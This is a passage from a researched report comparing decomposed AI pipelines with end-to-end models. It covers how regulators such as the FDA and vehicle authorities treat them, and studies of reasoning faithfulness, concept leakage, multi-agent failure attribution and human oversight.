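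De Fauw and colleagues then trained an end-to-end alternative, which went straight from the raw scan to the referral. Its error rate was also 5.5 per cent. The readable map therefore neither raised nor lowered accuracy, much as the readable credit model matched its opaque rivals. A regulator who looked only at these error rates would have no reason to prefer either design.

The two-stage design made the system easier to adapt when the hospital used a different make of scanner. The original system got 46.6 per cent of referrals wrong on the new scans, because the first network wrongly labelled the unfamiliar image texture as extra layers of tissue. The team marked up 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only that network, which cut the error rate to 3.4 per cent, or 4 patients out of 116. They needed no new scans with confirmed referrals. An end-to-end network would presumably have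 needed some, and these take longer to collect because they require a final diagnosis.

It is less certain that the map makes doctors better at catching the system's mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues expected it to help most in ambiguous cases, which are common. Even with all the information, the eight clinicians all agreed on only 63.5 per cent of patients. But the study compared the system with clinicians, and didn't test whether clinicians did better with the map than with the recommendation alone. The map also holds only one label at each point, so signs of disease that the labels don't capture might not reach the second stage.

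### The first test to work without a specialist

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Staff in an ordinary doctor's practice take two photographs of each eye. The software then reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the photographs aren't good enough to tell.

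IDx-DR is a decomposed pipeline. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes separate detectors for the characteristic signs of the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. The developers trained the neural-network detectors one at a time, on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm, also trained separately, combines the findings into one answer.

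Abràmoff and colleagues give two reasons for this design besides its resemblance to how specialists work. The detectors overlap, so a small disturbance in the image is less likely to cause errors in all of them. And bleeding in the retina means the same thing in patients of every ethnic group, which should reduce the risk of bias. In the trial, race and ethnicity had no significant effect on accuracy. That is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the detectors without testing an end-to-end model on the same patients.

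The trial, which the manufacturer funded, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices, and 819 could be fully analysed. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people who had the disease, a *sensitivity* of 87.4 per cent. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a *specificity* of 89.5 per cent. The organisers had deliberately recruited some patients at higher risk, and correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. The targets, which they had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85 and 82.5 per cent. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the manufacturer access to it until the trial ended.

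A nearly identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The drop of about ten points had several likely causes, including photographs taken by newly trained staff and a stricter reference standard. A reviewer could have studied the lesion detectors closely without predicting the drop, which helps explain why regulators want clinical trials.

The listed outputs that a practice receives from IDx-DR include the verdict but not the lesion findings. This makes sense because the people taking the photographs had four hours of training and, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, primary care doctors may not feel comfortable judging a retina. But a system can then be opaque to its users even if its engineers can inspect each stage. The Moorfields map is useful because an eye specialist reads it.

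### What the FDA asked to see

IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so the FDA wrote a new regulation for it. As set out in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, the online edition of the US federal rules, a company that sells retinal diagnostic software must provide:

- documentation with "a full characterization of technical parameters of the software", including its algorithms, and measures for dealing with the failure of any subsystem;
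- clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and related measures, with confidence intervals, under realistic conditions of use;
- a training programme for users, and a test of whether it works;
- a protocol for judging which later changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- labelling that covers the type of output, the factors that degrade image quality, and the results of the clinical tests.

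Only the documentation and the change protocol cover the software's internals, and both are for the FDA. A company can characterise the parameters of one large network as fully as those of six small ones. Users must receive information about performance and correct use, much as under Article 13 of the AI Act, whose high-risk duties will apply to medical devices from 2028. The FDA regulation does not require an intermediate output that a doctor can read.

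A neighbouring FDA rule, for software that helps clinicians judge whether a lesion on a scan might be cancer, requires slightly more. According to eCFR, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs and limitations, and "each major component or block". As with the AI Act's technical file, a pipeline may simply have more to describe.

Some evidence suggests that decomposition still helped IDx-DR. The FDA's decision summary, republished in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, notes that the design can analyse "the specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". The next sentence says that the company will make future improvements within the same medically relevant framework, and the protocol for changes follows. The reviewers apparently noticed the lesion detectors and may have found later versions easier to predict because of them. But the pass marks concerned sensitivity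 and specificity, and the resulting regulation doesn't mention disease features.

### The rivals that followed

Once the FDA has authorised the first device of a type, later devices can take a shorter route if their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. At least three retinal tests have been cleared this way. If the agency had valued IDx-DR's structure for its own sake, it could have questioned whether a product with a different structure was equivalent.

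| Product and year | Design, as far as the companies disclose it | People in the main analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, 2018 | Separate lesion detectors, then an algorithm that combines them | 819 | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| EyeArt, 2020 | Several networks with specific tasks, then a combined result | 655 | 92.9–100% | 85.2–92.0% |
| AEYE-DS, 2022 | Deep learning, structure not disclosed | 462 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
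| iPredict-DR, 2026 | Deep neural networks, little further detail | 871 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

(The EyeArt figures are ranges because the company reported four groups of patients separately, and they count eyes, not people. The AEYE-DS figures are for one photograph per eye.)

According to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, EyeArt uses several deep networks for specific classification tasks and combines their results in a "clinically aligned framework", so it isn't an end-to-end model. That description could fit a design close to IDx-DR's detectors or a much looser one. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt* gives one sentence to the differences between the two products' algorithms, concluding that they raise no new issues of safety and effectiveness and that the clinical performance data support them.

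The summary for AEYE-DS compares the product with IDx-DR on about two dozen characteristics, including the camera, the minimum image size, sterility and radiation safety. For "mechanism of action", both columns read "Artificial Intelligence software as a medical device". No row covers how either product gets from a photograph to a diagnosis. The summary, as reproduced by Innolitics, lists five software components, but one performs the whole diagnosis and the other four handle the user's screen, data transfer, reports and security.

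The discussion of AEYE-DS was about how many mistakes of each kind were tolerable. The product detected 53 of the 57 people with the disease and correctly gave a negative result to 370 of the 405 without it. The company also tested a version that used two photographs per eye. Its sensitivity was slightly higher, at 94.7 per cent, but its specificity of 88.6 per cent was too low because the bottom of the confidence interval, 85.2 per cent, fell below the company's goal of 87. The company argued that this would only lead to some unnecessary visits to an eye doctor, and the FDA cleared both versions.

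FDA cleared iPredict-DR, the newest of the four, on 2 July 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). In the trial data that Innolitics reproduces, iPredict-DR's sensitivity was 85.6 per cent, slightly below IDx-DR's.

AEYE Health's staff believe that newer methods have made their product better than the early ones. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a paper on three trials, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) criticise IDx-DR's sensitivity and its frequent need for eye drops to widen the pupil. They estimate that the two earlier products account for less than 0.1 per cent of US screenings. With a handheld camera, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent in one trial, and 93 and 89 per cent in another. The paper's title refers to "over 1,200 patients", but the second trial rephotographed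 317 people from the first, so the number of different people is closer to 900.

These figures don't show that less decomposed systems are more accurate. Only 57 people in the first AEYE-DS trial had the disease, so one more missed case would have lowered its sensitivity by almost two percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 83.3 to 97.2 per cent for AEYE-DS and from 81.9 to 92.9 per cent for IDx-DR. The trials also recruited different kinds of patients, and IDx-DR's sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes. The Moorfields comparison is still the only like-for-like one in this field, and neither approach did better in it.

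The record is more informative about the effect of regulation. The FDA first authorised a product built from lesion detectors, then accepted products based on clinical trials even though their public files contain little or nothing about readable stages. This is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that readable internals weren't a condition of approval. The companies prepare these files themselves, so a reader can't tell what the reviewers asked in private, and AEYE-DS may have lesion detectors that its maker prefers not to describe. The files also cover only products that were authorised, so they wouldn't show whether the FDA had deterred developers of opaque systems from applying.

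The history of IDx-DR is also a reason not to read too much into the order of events. Its developers had published versions of the algorithm for almost two decades, starting long before deep learning could do the task in one step, so they probably didn't choose lesion detectors to please a regulator.

### Where US health law does reward a readable basis

The FDA's general approach to transparency fits this record. The principles it issued with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available, to the people who need to know. A manufacturer whose model has no explainable logic can still communicate the rest.

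In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 goes further. It excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so that software needs no FDA authorisation. Among other conditions, the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. A program that reads a patient's records and recommends a change of drug may qualify if it shows the kidney test, the current dose and the guideline it applied, but almost certainly won't if it returns only the name of a drug.

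This incentive could favour a pipeline, because the reward is large and a black box can't qualify for it, however well tested. But it excludes software that analyses medical images, so none of the retinal systems could have benefited. It also requires a basis that a clinician can review, but not necessarily a record of every step. A developer might therefore try to qualify a single language model that cites the right guideline, even though the citation might not reflect what produced the recommendation.

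In a 2024 rule, the US health department instead required developers of certified electronic health record software to let users see certain facts about the predictive tools they supplied, such as the data behind a tool and how well it had performed in tests. These facts describe a tool in general rather than its individual recommendations, so they would be about as easy to supply for an end-to-end model as for a decomposed pipeline. In December 2025 the department proposed to drop the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

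### Driving with and without separate stages

A conventional automated car divides its work into four stages. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van.

1. *Perception* turns the data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects. There is a cyclist 18 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres a second.
2. *Prediction* estimates what each object will do. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van.
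3. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed. The car will slow down and stay behind.
4. *Control* turns the plan into steering and braking.

An engineer can read what passes between the stages of a decomposed driving system and see, for instance, that it detected a cyclist but wrongly predicted that the cyclist would go straight. An end-to-end model learns from recorded driving to turn video directly into a path, or even into steering and braking commands, and may never produce a list of objects.

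Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has been the best-known defender of separate stages. Two of its leaders, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, argued in a 2016 paper that when a system has to be extremely accurate, end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training meaningful parts one by one. They proved this for cases they had constructed, so it may not hold for a real car. Wayve, a British company, took the opposite view in 2021, calling for driving software built around machine learning from the start. In early 2024, Tesla told customers that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of its hand-written code for driving on city streets.

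Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has worked on designs that fall between decomposed pipelines and end-to-end models. Its research model EMMA, published in 2024, is one large model that takes in camera images and writes out a planned path as text, and it can also write out the objects and the road layout. In late 2025 Waymo said that the parts of its main driving system train together and exchange learned signals that people cannot read. It said the system also produces readable objects and road features, which Waymo uses for safety checks.

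Such a hybrid gives an investigator much of what a pipeline would, except that its list of objects may not explain the car's path. The planner in the four-stage car works only from that list, so an error in the list explains an error in the path. In a hybrid, the path may also depend on signals that never appear in the list, so the car could report the cyclist correctly and still plan as if the road were clear.

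### What the rules for automated cars cover

The UN's 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, which the EU and many other countries apply, comes closest to the FDA's approach. The manufacturer must explain the system's outline architecture and safety analysis to an approval authority, and the car must pass tests on a track and on the road. The car must also carry a recorder that stores events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. The listed events don't include what the car perceived or predicted, so an end-to-end system can comply as easily as a pipeline. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles likewise combine an audit of safety management with tests and reports from the road. China issued a mandatory standard for recorders in automated cars in 2024.

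US federal regulators don't approve a car's design before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and since 2021 they have had to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. States can require permits, as California does for driverless taxis. Tesla could therefore give its end-to-end system to US customers without any federal decision on whether such a system was acceptable, so the release shouldn't be counted as federal approval.

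Driving is a much weaker natural experiment than eye screening. Tesla's 2024 software required a human driver to watch the road and take over, while Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel. The two products also carry different legal responsibilities, use different sensors and drive in different places, so a difference in crashes per kilometre could have many causes besides the number of stages in their software. The written rules are better evidence, and they focus on safety analysis, tests and what happened on the road. An authority that audits a safety analysis could still find a pipeline easier to assess, because its manufacturer can argue separately that the car sees cyclists and that it keeps its distance from them.

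Readable stages have been most clearly useful for investigating crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross its path. Investigators could identify this fault because the software had separate perception and prediction stages and had logged the output of each. With an end-to-end model, they would have had the video and the car's reaction, and would have needed to experiment on the network to work out why the car didn't brake.

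## Whether recorded steps show how a result was reached

The Uber test car's log was useful because the car's planning depended on the classifications and predictions recorded in it. An auditor can't assume this of every pipeline. A recorded step may have had little effect on the result, or an intermediate output may have come to mean something other than its label, so the auditor could read every line and still misunderstand the decision. Even when the recorded steps do show how the result was reached, someone still has to find the faulty one.

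### Testing whether a step mattered

Suppose the bank in the loan example replaces its risk network with a language model that writes a page of notes about each applicant and then recommends approval or refusal. These notes are visible reasoning, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. They may not be faithful, since the model might have made the same recommendation whatever it wrote.

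Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers interfere with the process and see whether the answer changes. They have three common ways of doing this:

- *Cut the reasoning short.* They delete the second half of the notes and ask for a recommendation. If it stays the same, the deleted half probably didn't matter.
- *Plant a mistake.* They change debts of 310 euros a month to 3,100 and let the model continue from there. If it still recommends approval, it probably wasn't relying on that part of the notes.
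- *Add a biasing hint.* They insert a remark that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the recommendation changes and the notes never mention the manager, the notes have left out a real cause.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used all three tests to find out whether decomposition helps. One example asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the fully decomposed version, the model splits this question into subquestions, such as when each band formed. Separate calls to the model answer the subquestions without seeing the original question, and a last call combines the answers. In a halfway version, a single call writes and answers all the subquestions. The study compared both versions with ordinary visible reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, elementary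 science and common misconceptions.

| | Ordinary visible reasoning | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (score from the cutting test) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

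Separate calls did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but they were about four percentage points less accurate than visible reasoning. When the model was given worked examples and answered directly, without written reasoning, it got 79.7 per cent right. Separate calls therefore kept only about a third of the accuracy that visible reasoning added over direct answers.

Writing in subquestions wasn't enough by itself, because when everything was in one call, a wrong suggestion from the user did even more damage than it did to ordinary reasoning. The separate calls seem to have helped mainly because they withheld information. When a call contains only "When was the band Paramore formed?", the model can't adjust its answer to suit the user's opinion. The last call still includes the original question and the user's suggestion, which may be why some of the damage remained. A subtler hint,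 in which every worked example had "A" as its answer, made little difference to any of the three methods.

Withholding information also caused some of the errors. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the missing context, and sometimes asked them again and still got no answer. Occasionally the subanswers supported several of the choices, and the trace did not show how the last call had picked one. An auditor wants the answer to depend on the recorded steps, as it did in the planted-mistake test, but that dependence also makes a genuine mistake in one step more likely to make the answer wrong.

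The experiment used one model from the Claude 1.3 generation, so its percentages and the size of the accuracy gap are out of date. The point about withheld information should hold for longer because it depends much more on what each call receives than on how capable the model is, although a more capable model might still guess the original question from a subquestion. A later section covers how faithful a single model's visible reasoning is today, which matters more for end-to-end models.

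The original loan pipeline passes the cutting test because its lending rule receives only a few figures. A chain of language-model calls may fail the test if every call receives the whole application as well as the notes from earlier calls, because the last call can then base its output on the application alone. An auditor therefore needs to check what information each component receives.

### When a label stops matching its contents

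A recorded step can strongly affect the result and still be misleading, because of what researchers call leakage. Suppose the applicant's bank statements show gambling payments, but the extracted table has no column for gambling. If the bank trains all its components jointly to predict defaults, the extraction model could learn to output a slightly lower income for gamblers, and the risk network could learn to respond to the difference. The trace would then show an income of 2,391 euros for someone who earns 2,400, which would look like a small misreading but would actually encode information about gambling.

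Neural module networks are pipelines of small trained networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check whether all the dogs in a pair of photographs are black, the system finds the dogs, counts them, filters out the ones that aren't black, counts again and compares the two numbers. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did what their names suggested. The researchers marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples and scored how closely the modules' actual outputs matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest attainable score was 0.89, because the software that proposed objects had missed some.

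A network trained only on the final true-or-false answers got 71.2 per cent of them right, almost as many as an end-to-end model (71.7 per cent). Its modules scored 0.11. In one example, "find" skipped a dog that wasn't black, so it was doing some of the filtering that a separate module was meant to do. In another, the system correctly counted three objects although the output of "find" was meaningless. Reading the program would have given a person a clear but mostly false idea of how the system worked.

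Subramanian and colleagues found several causes, and two of them again involved components that received too much information. The counting module could use the image directly, so it could count without relying on "find". The system also represented each word by numbers that reflected the rest of the sentence, so when the sentence was about llamas eating, "find llamas" in effect looked for eating llamas and missed the llamas in the picture. The team gave the counting module less information, hid the irrelevant words and trained "find" and "filter" on separate labelled examples. With all three changes, accuracy fell to 68.7 per cent. The faithfulness score rose considerably, to 0.47, but this is still only about half of the attainable score.

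The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. On a second task, answering questions about written passages, training some modules on their own correct outputs made the modules more faithful and the answers very slightly more accurate.

### Concept bottleneck models

Most research on leakage uses a simpler two-stage design, the concept bottleneck model. A first network estimates named concepts, and a second stage uses only those estimates to reach the result. The Moorfields eye system, with its tissue map and referral network, has much the same structure.

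Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 features. They trained the stages in different ways. With independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts, which people have labelled. With joint training, both stages learn together to minimise

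error in the result + λ × error in the concepts.

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. When λ is zero, the concepts are only labels on the middle layer of an end-to-end model.

For the X-rays, the readable models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. For the birds, the ordinary network got 17.5 per cent wrong, the jointly trained model 19.9 per cent and the independently trained model 24.0 per cent. Joint training thus recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a developer who looked only at these figures would choose it over independent training.

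In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found another effect of joint training by rebuilding the X-ray model with just one concept at a time. A single concept, such as whether a knee has bone spurs, isn't enough to grade arthritis very well. Predictions from the true value of one concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, on a scale from 0 to 3. The jointly trained model's error was only 0.44 to 0.50 with its own version of the same single concept, almost as low as its 0.42 with all ten. The number labelled "bone spurs" must therefore have contained much more information than whether the knee had bone spurs. Independently trained models had about the same error as predictions from the true concept.

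In symbols, leakage about the result is present when

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*),

where *y* is the correct result, *c* is the true value of a concept, *ĉ* is the model's estimate of it, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An honest estimate of bone spurs shouldn't reveal more about the grade than the bone spurs do.

Leakage matters most when someone corrects an error. Koh and colleagues found that replacing two concept estimates with the radiologists' values normally reduced the X-ray model's error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In a jointly trained model with a small λ, replacing the estimates with the true values made the result slightly worse. A loan officer who corrected a misread payslip in a pipeline like that could get a less accurate score.

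Ordinary accuracy tests can completely miss extra information hidden in recorded steps. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of simple 3D shapes that got every concept and every final answer right. Yet when the concept estimates were replaced with the true values, one model did much worse than the other. Since it had already classified every concept correctly, the replacement presumably did little more than turn a value like 0.93 into 1. The model had stored other information in the decimals. An auditor who compared a thousand income estimates with payslips could likewise find them accurate enough and miss other information stored in the last few euros.

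### How to prevent leakage, and whether to

Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to four main causes: too little weight on the concepts in training, estimates that can hold more detail than the concept needs, a second stage too simple for the task, and missing concepts. The most dependable remedy they tested was to train the stages independently and pass on only yes-or-no values, which have no decimals that could carry extra information. A bank can't reduce income to a yes-or-no value, but it could train the extraction model only on correctly labelled payslips and round the model's figures.

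Arranging the concepts in a tree may also help. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues mathematically that a model with enough concepts in a single layer can usually tell the classes apart even if the concepts are random and meaningless. It proposes a tree of small decisions instead, each using only its own few concepts, so that far more random concepts are needed to tell the classes apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) allows some leakage but confines it to refining the main rules of a decision tree.

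Missing concepts are the hardest cause to remove. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts a doctor can see in a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model can detect some trace of the spread in its input, training will reward it for encoding that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade would then unknowingly change the model's estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

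*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should allow some leakage because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of 112 bird features. A model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly, while one with 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 named features identified 73.3 per cent. He had trained the second model to give good answers when someone filled in the true features, and it still responded well to corrections. It also gave the named features much the same importance as the model without leakage did. He considers a partial explanation from an accurate model better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

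This argument is strong for a developer but weaker for an auditor, because the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that nobody can read. Still, unnamed values in a separate channel are much easier for an auditor to deal with than information hidden inside a figure labelled "income", because the auditor can see that the channel exists and can blank it out to find out how many decisions depend on it. A bank that uses this design ought to mention the channel in its explanations to applicants, since the GDPR requires an account of the procedure the bank actually applied.

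A regulator might prefer to set a limit on a measured leakage score. Parisini and colleagues' scores correlate with how well models respond to corrections, though only moderately on skin-lesion images. A low score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports nearly zero leakage for one design. The score is that low because the design predicts the result from the image and not from its concepts. A leakage limit would therefore have to come with a test of whether the concepts affect the result at all.

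### What a trace proves when each step is opaque

A complete log shows what each component passed to the next, even if the components themselves are opaque. As with the misread payslip, an auditor can check a recorded value against outside evidence, correct it and rerun the later steps. If the result changes, the value affected it in that case, even if nobody can explain why the next component responded as it did.

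To rerun the later steps, the auditor needs the components as well as the trace. This could be a problem for the many companies that Pan and colleagues found using closed commercial models, because a supplier may withdraw the version that made the decision. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a single approval after correcting the figure could be chance. Suppose the bank ran the original file ten times and got nine refusals, then ran the corrected file ten times and got one refusal. The misreading almost certainly mattered. If the counts were six and five instead, the auditor would learn very little about the misreading, but would have the worrying finding that the system often reaches different decisions on the same file.

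In a jointly trained pipeline, a recorded value may carry information other than what it is supposed to represent, so changing the value and seeing the answer change isn't enough to show how the result was reached. An auditor would also want to know how each component was trained and whether accurate corrections generally improve the results. The AI Act's technical file should cover the training, but neither Article 12 nor Annex IV clearly requires a test of corrections.

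### Finding the step that failed

When a four-stage loan pipeline goes wrong, the officer has only four stages to check. Systems made of several AI agents can take dozens of steps, and the agents decide what to do next. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems and tried to find the step responsible for each.

The researchers' definition of the responsible step resembles what the loan officer did with the payslip. A step is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected and the later steps following correctly from it. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. For most failures, the researchers could only judge what a corrected run would have looked like, because the agents had searched the web and reacted to what they found.

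Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked a fact or the fact wasn't there. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and they settled these by discussion. So even with a complete log, identifying the faulty step was slow for specialists and partly a matter of opinion.

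The researchers then gave the job to GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Most of the logs came from automatically generated systems and had at most ten steps. The others came from Magentic-One, a carefully designed system of five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

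| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| Repeated halving | 37% | 20% | 40% or more | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

(The figures average runs in which the model knew the right answer to the original task and runs in which it didn't.)

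Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent at fault, but on the short logs it found the faulty step less often than guessing did. Averaged over all conditions, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, hardly any of the identified steps were right. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early reasoning models, were not consistently better.

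Much stronger models are now available, so automated auditors may now do better than these results. Better procedures have also helped. RAFFLES, a 2025 system in which one model proposes a fault and others check its reasoning, found the right agent and step in over 40 per cent of the short logs and over 20 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. That is a large improvement, but a court or regulator would still want a person to check the result.

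An auditor may not need the exact step. When GPT-4o read the whole Magentic-One log at once, it came within five steps of the error 43 per cent of the time, which would save a human reader some work. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. Many unreliable diagnoses could therefore help a supervisor find which part of a system needs repair, even though an individual applicant couldn't rely on any one of them.

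Some failures don't have a single faulty step. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, breakdowns between agents (such as one withholding information that another needs), and missing or inadequate checks of the result. If one agent fails to ask for a missing fact and another fails to offer it, the log may contain no false statement.

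These findings apply less to fixed pipelines. Each stage of the loan pipeline has a definite job, and misreading a payslip is an error whatever the later stages do with the result. Developers of fixed pipelines would probably find faults more easily than Zhang and colleagues did, although an auditor would have much more to read in a pipeline with 20 subtasks than in one with four.

### Whether people notice the errors

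The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study knew that every log they read had ended in failure, but a loan officer has to notice which of the day's files contains an error.

Readable models don't reliably help people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model weighted features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its prediction. Across the experiments, which had 3,800 participants, people who saw a clear model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

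That model showed its weights, whereas a pipeline shows intermediate findings, which may be easier to check. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some saw the answer and the six concepts behind it, and some could also change those concepts and watch the answer update. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw. Its stages had been trained independently, so leakage shouldn't have been a serious problem.

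| Correct answers | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

People who saw the concepts as well as the answer scored only a few points higher than those who saw only the answer, and the overall difference was too small to rule out chance in either study. The benefit was clearer on emails the model had misjudged, where people who saw the concepts got 68 per cent right, against 55 per cent for the others. Human oversight is meant to catch such errors, so this is the best evidence here for showing intermediate outputs. But the researchers found no significant difference of this kind on the sparrows.

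People who could edit the concepts changed only 22 per cent of the wrong ones in the email study and 33 per cent in the sparrow study. They also changed 9 and 5 per cent of the right ones, respectively. About a third of them never changed anything. In the sparrow study, those who did make changes got 86 per cent of their answers right, significantly more than the 79 per cent for people who saw only the answer. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out participants who changed nothing made no difference in the email study.

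Unlike paid volunteers looking at ten sparrows, loan officers have training and may be answerable for their mistakes. But they also have hundreds of files to get through, and most of the figures they check will be right, so they could easily become less attentive than the volunteers.

The difference between the two studies gives a bank some guidance on what to show its officers. People can see whether a bird has a striped chest, but whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of judgement, and people corrected fewer of the errors there. An officer can check a monthly income figure fairly directly, provided the payslip is next to it, but has no easy way to tell whether an output such as "employment stability: low" is wrong.

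## Why checked parts do not guarantee a sound whole

An auditor could rely less on tired loan officers by testing the extraction model, the income estimate, the risk network and the lending rule before the bank uses the pipeline. The system as a whole can still be bad even if all four pass, so approving it on those results alone could be a mistake, even though four small tests sound easier to run than one large one.

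### How error rates combine

Suppose each of the four stages handles 98 per cent of files correctly, and the stages fail independently of one another. The share of files on which all four are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922,

or about 92 per cent, so the pipeline goes wrong nearly four times as often as any one stage. Longer chains do much worse. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that stages that are right 99 per cent of the time give a fully correct run 90.4 per cent of the time over 10 steps, and 36.6 per cent over 100.

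Real stages seldom fail independently, and a plain chain is right more often when their errors overlap. The pipeline would be right 98 per cent of the time if all four stages failed on the same files, perhaps the badly scanned ones, but 92 per cent of the time if no two failed on the same file.

Adding a component to check the others can raise the accuracy of the whole. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reviews finished decisions, correcting 60 per cent of the wrong ones and spoiling 1 per cent of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 92.2 to 96.0 per cent. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the earlier stages and corrects only 10 per cent of the wrong decisions, accuracy falls to 92.1 per cent.

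Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A bank that buys its reviewer from a second supplier probably gets less independence than it hopes for.

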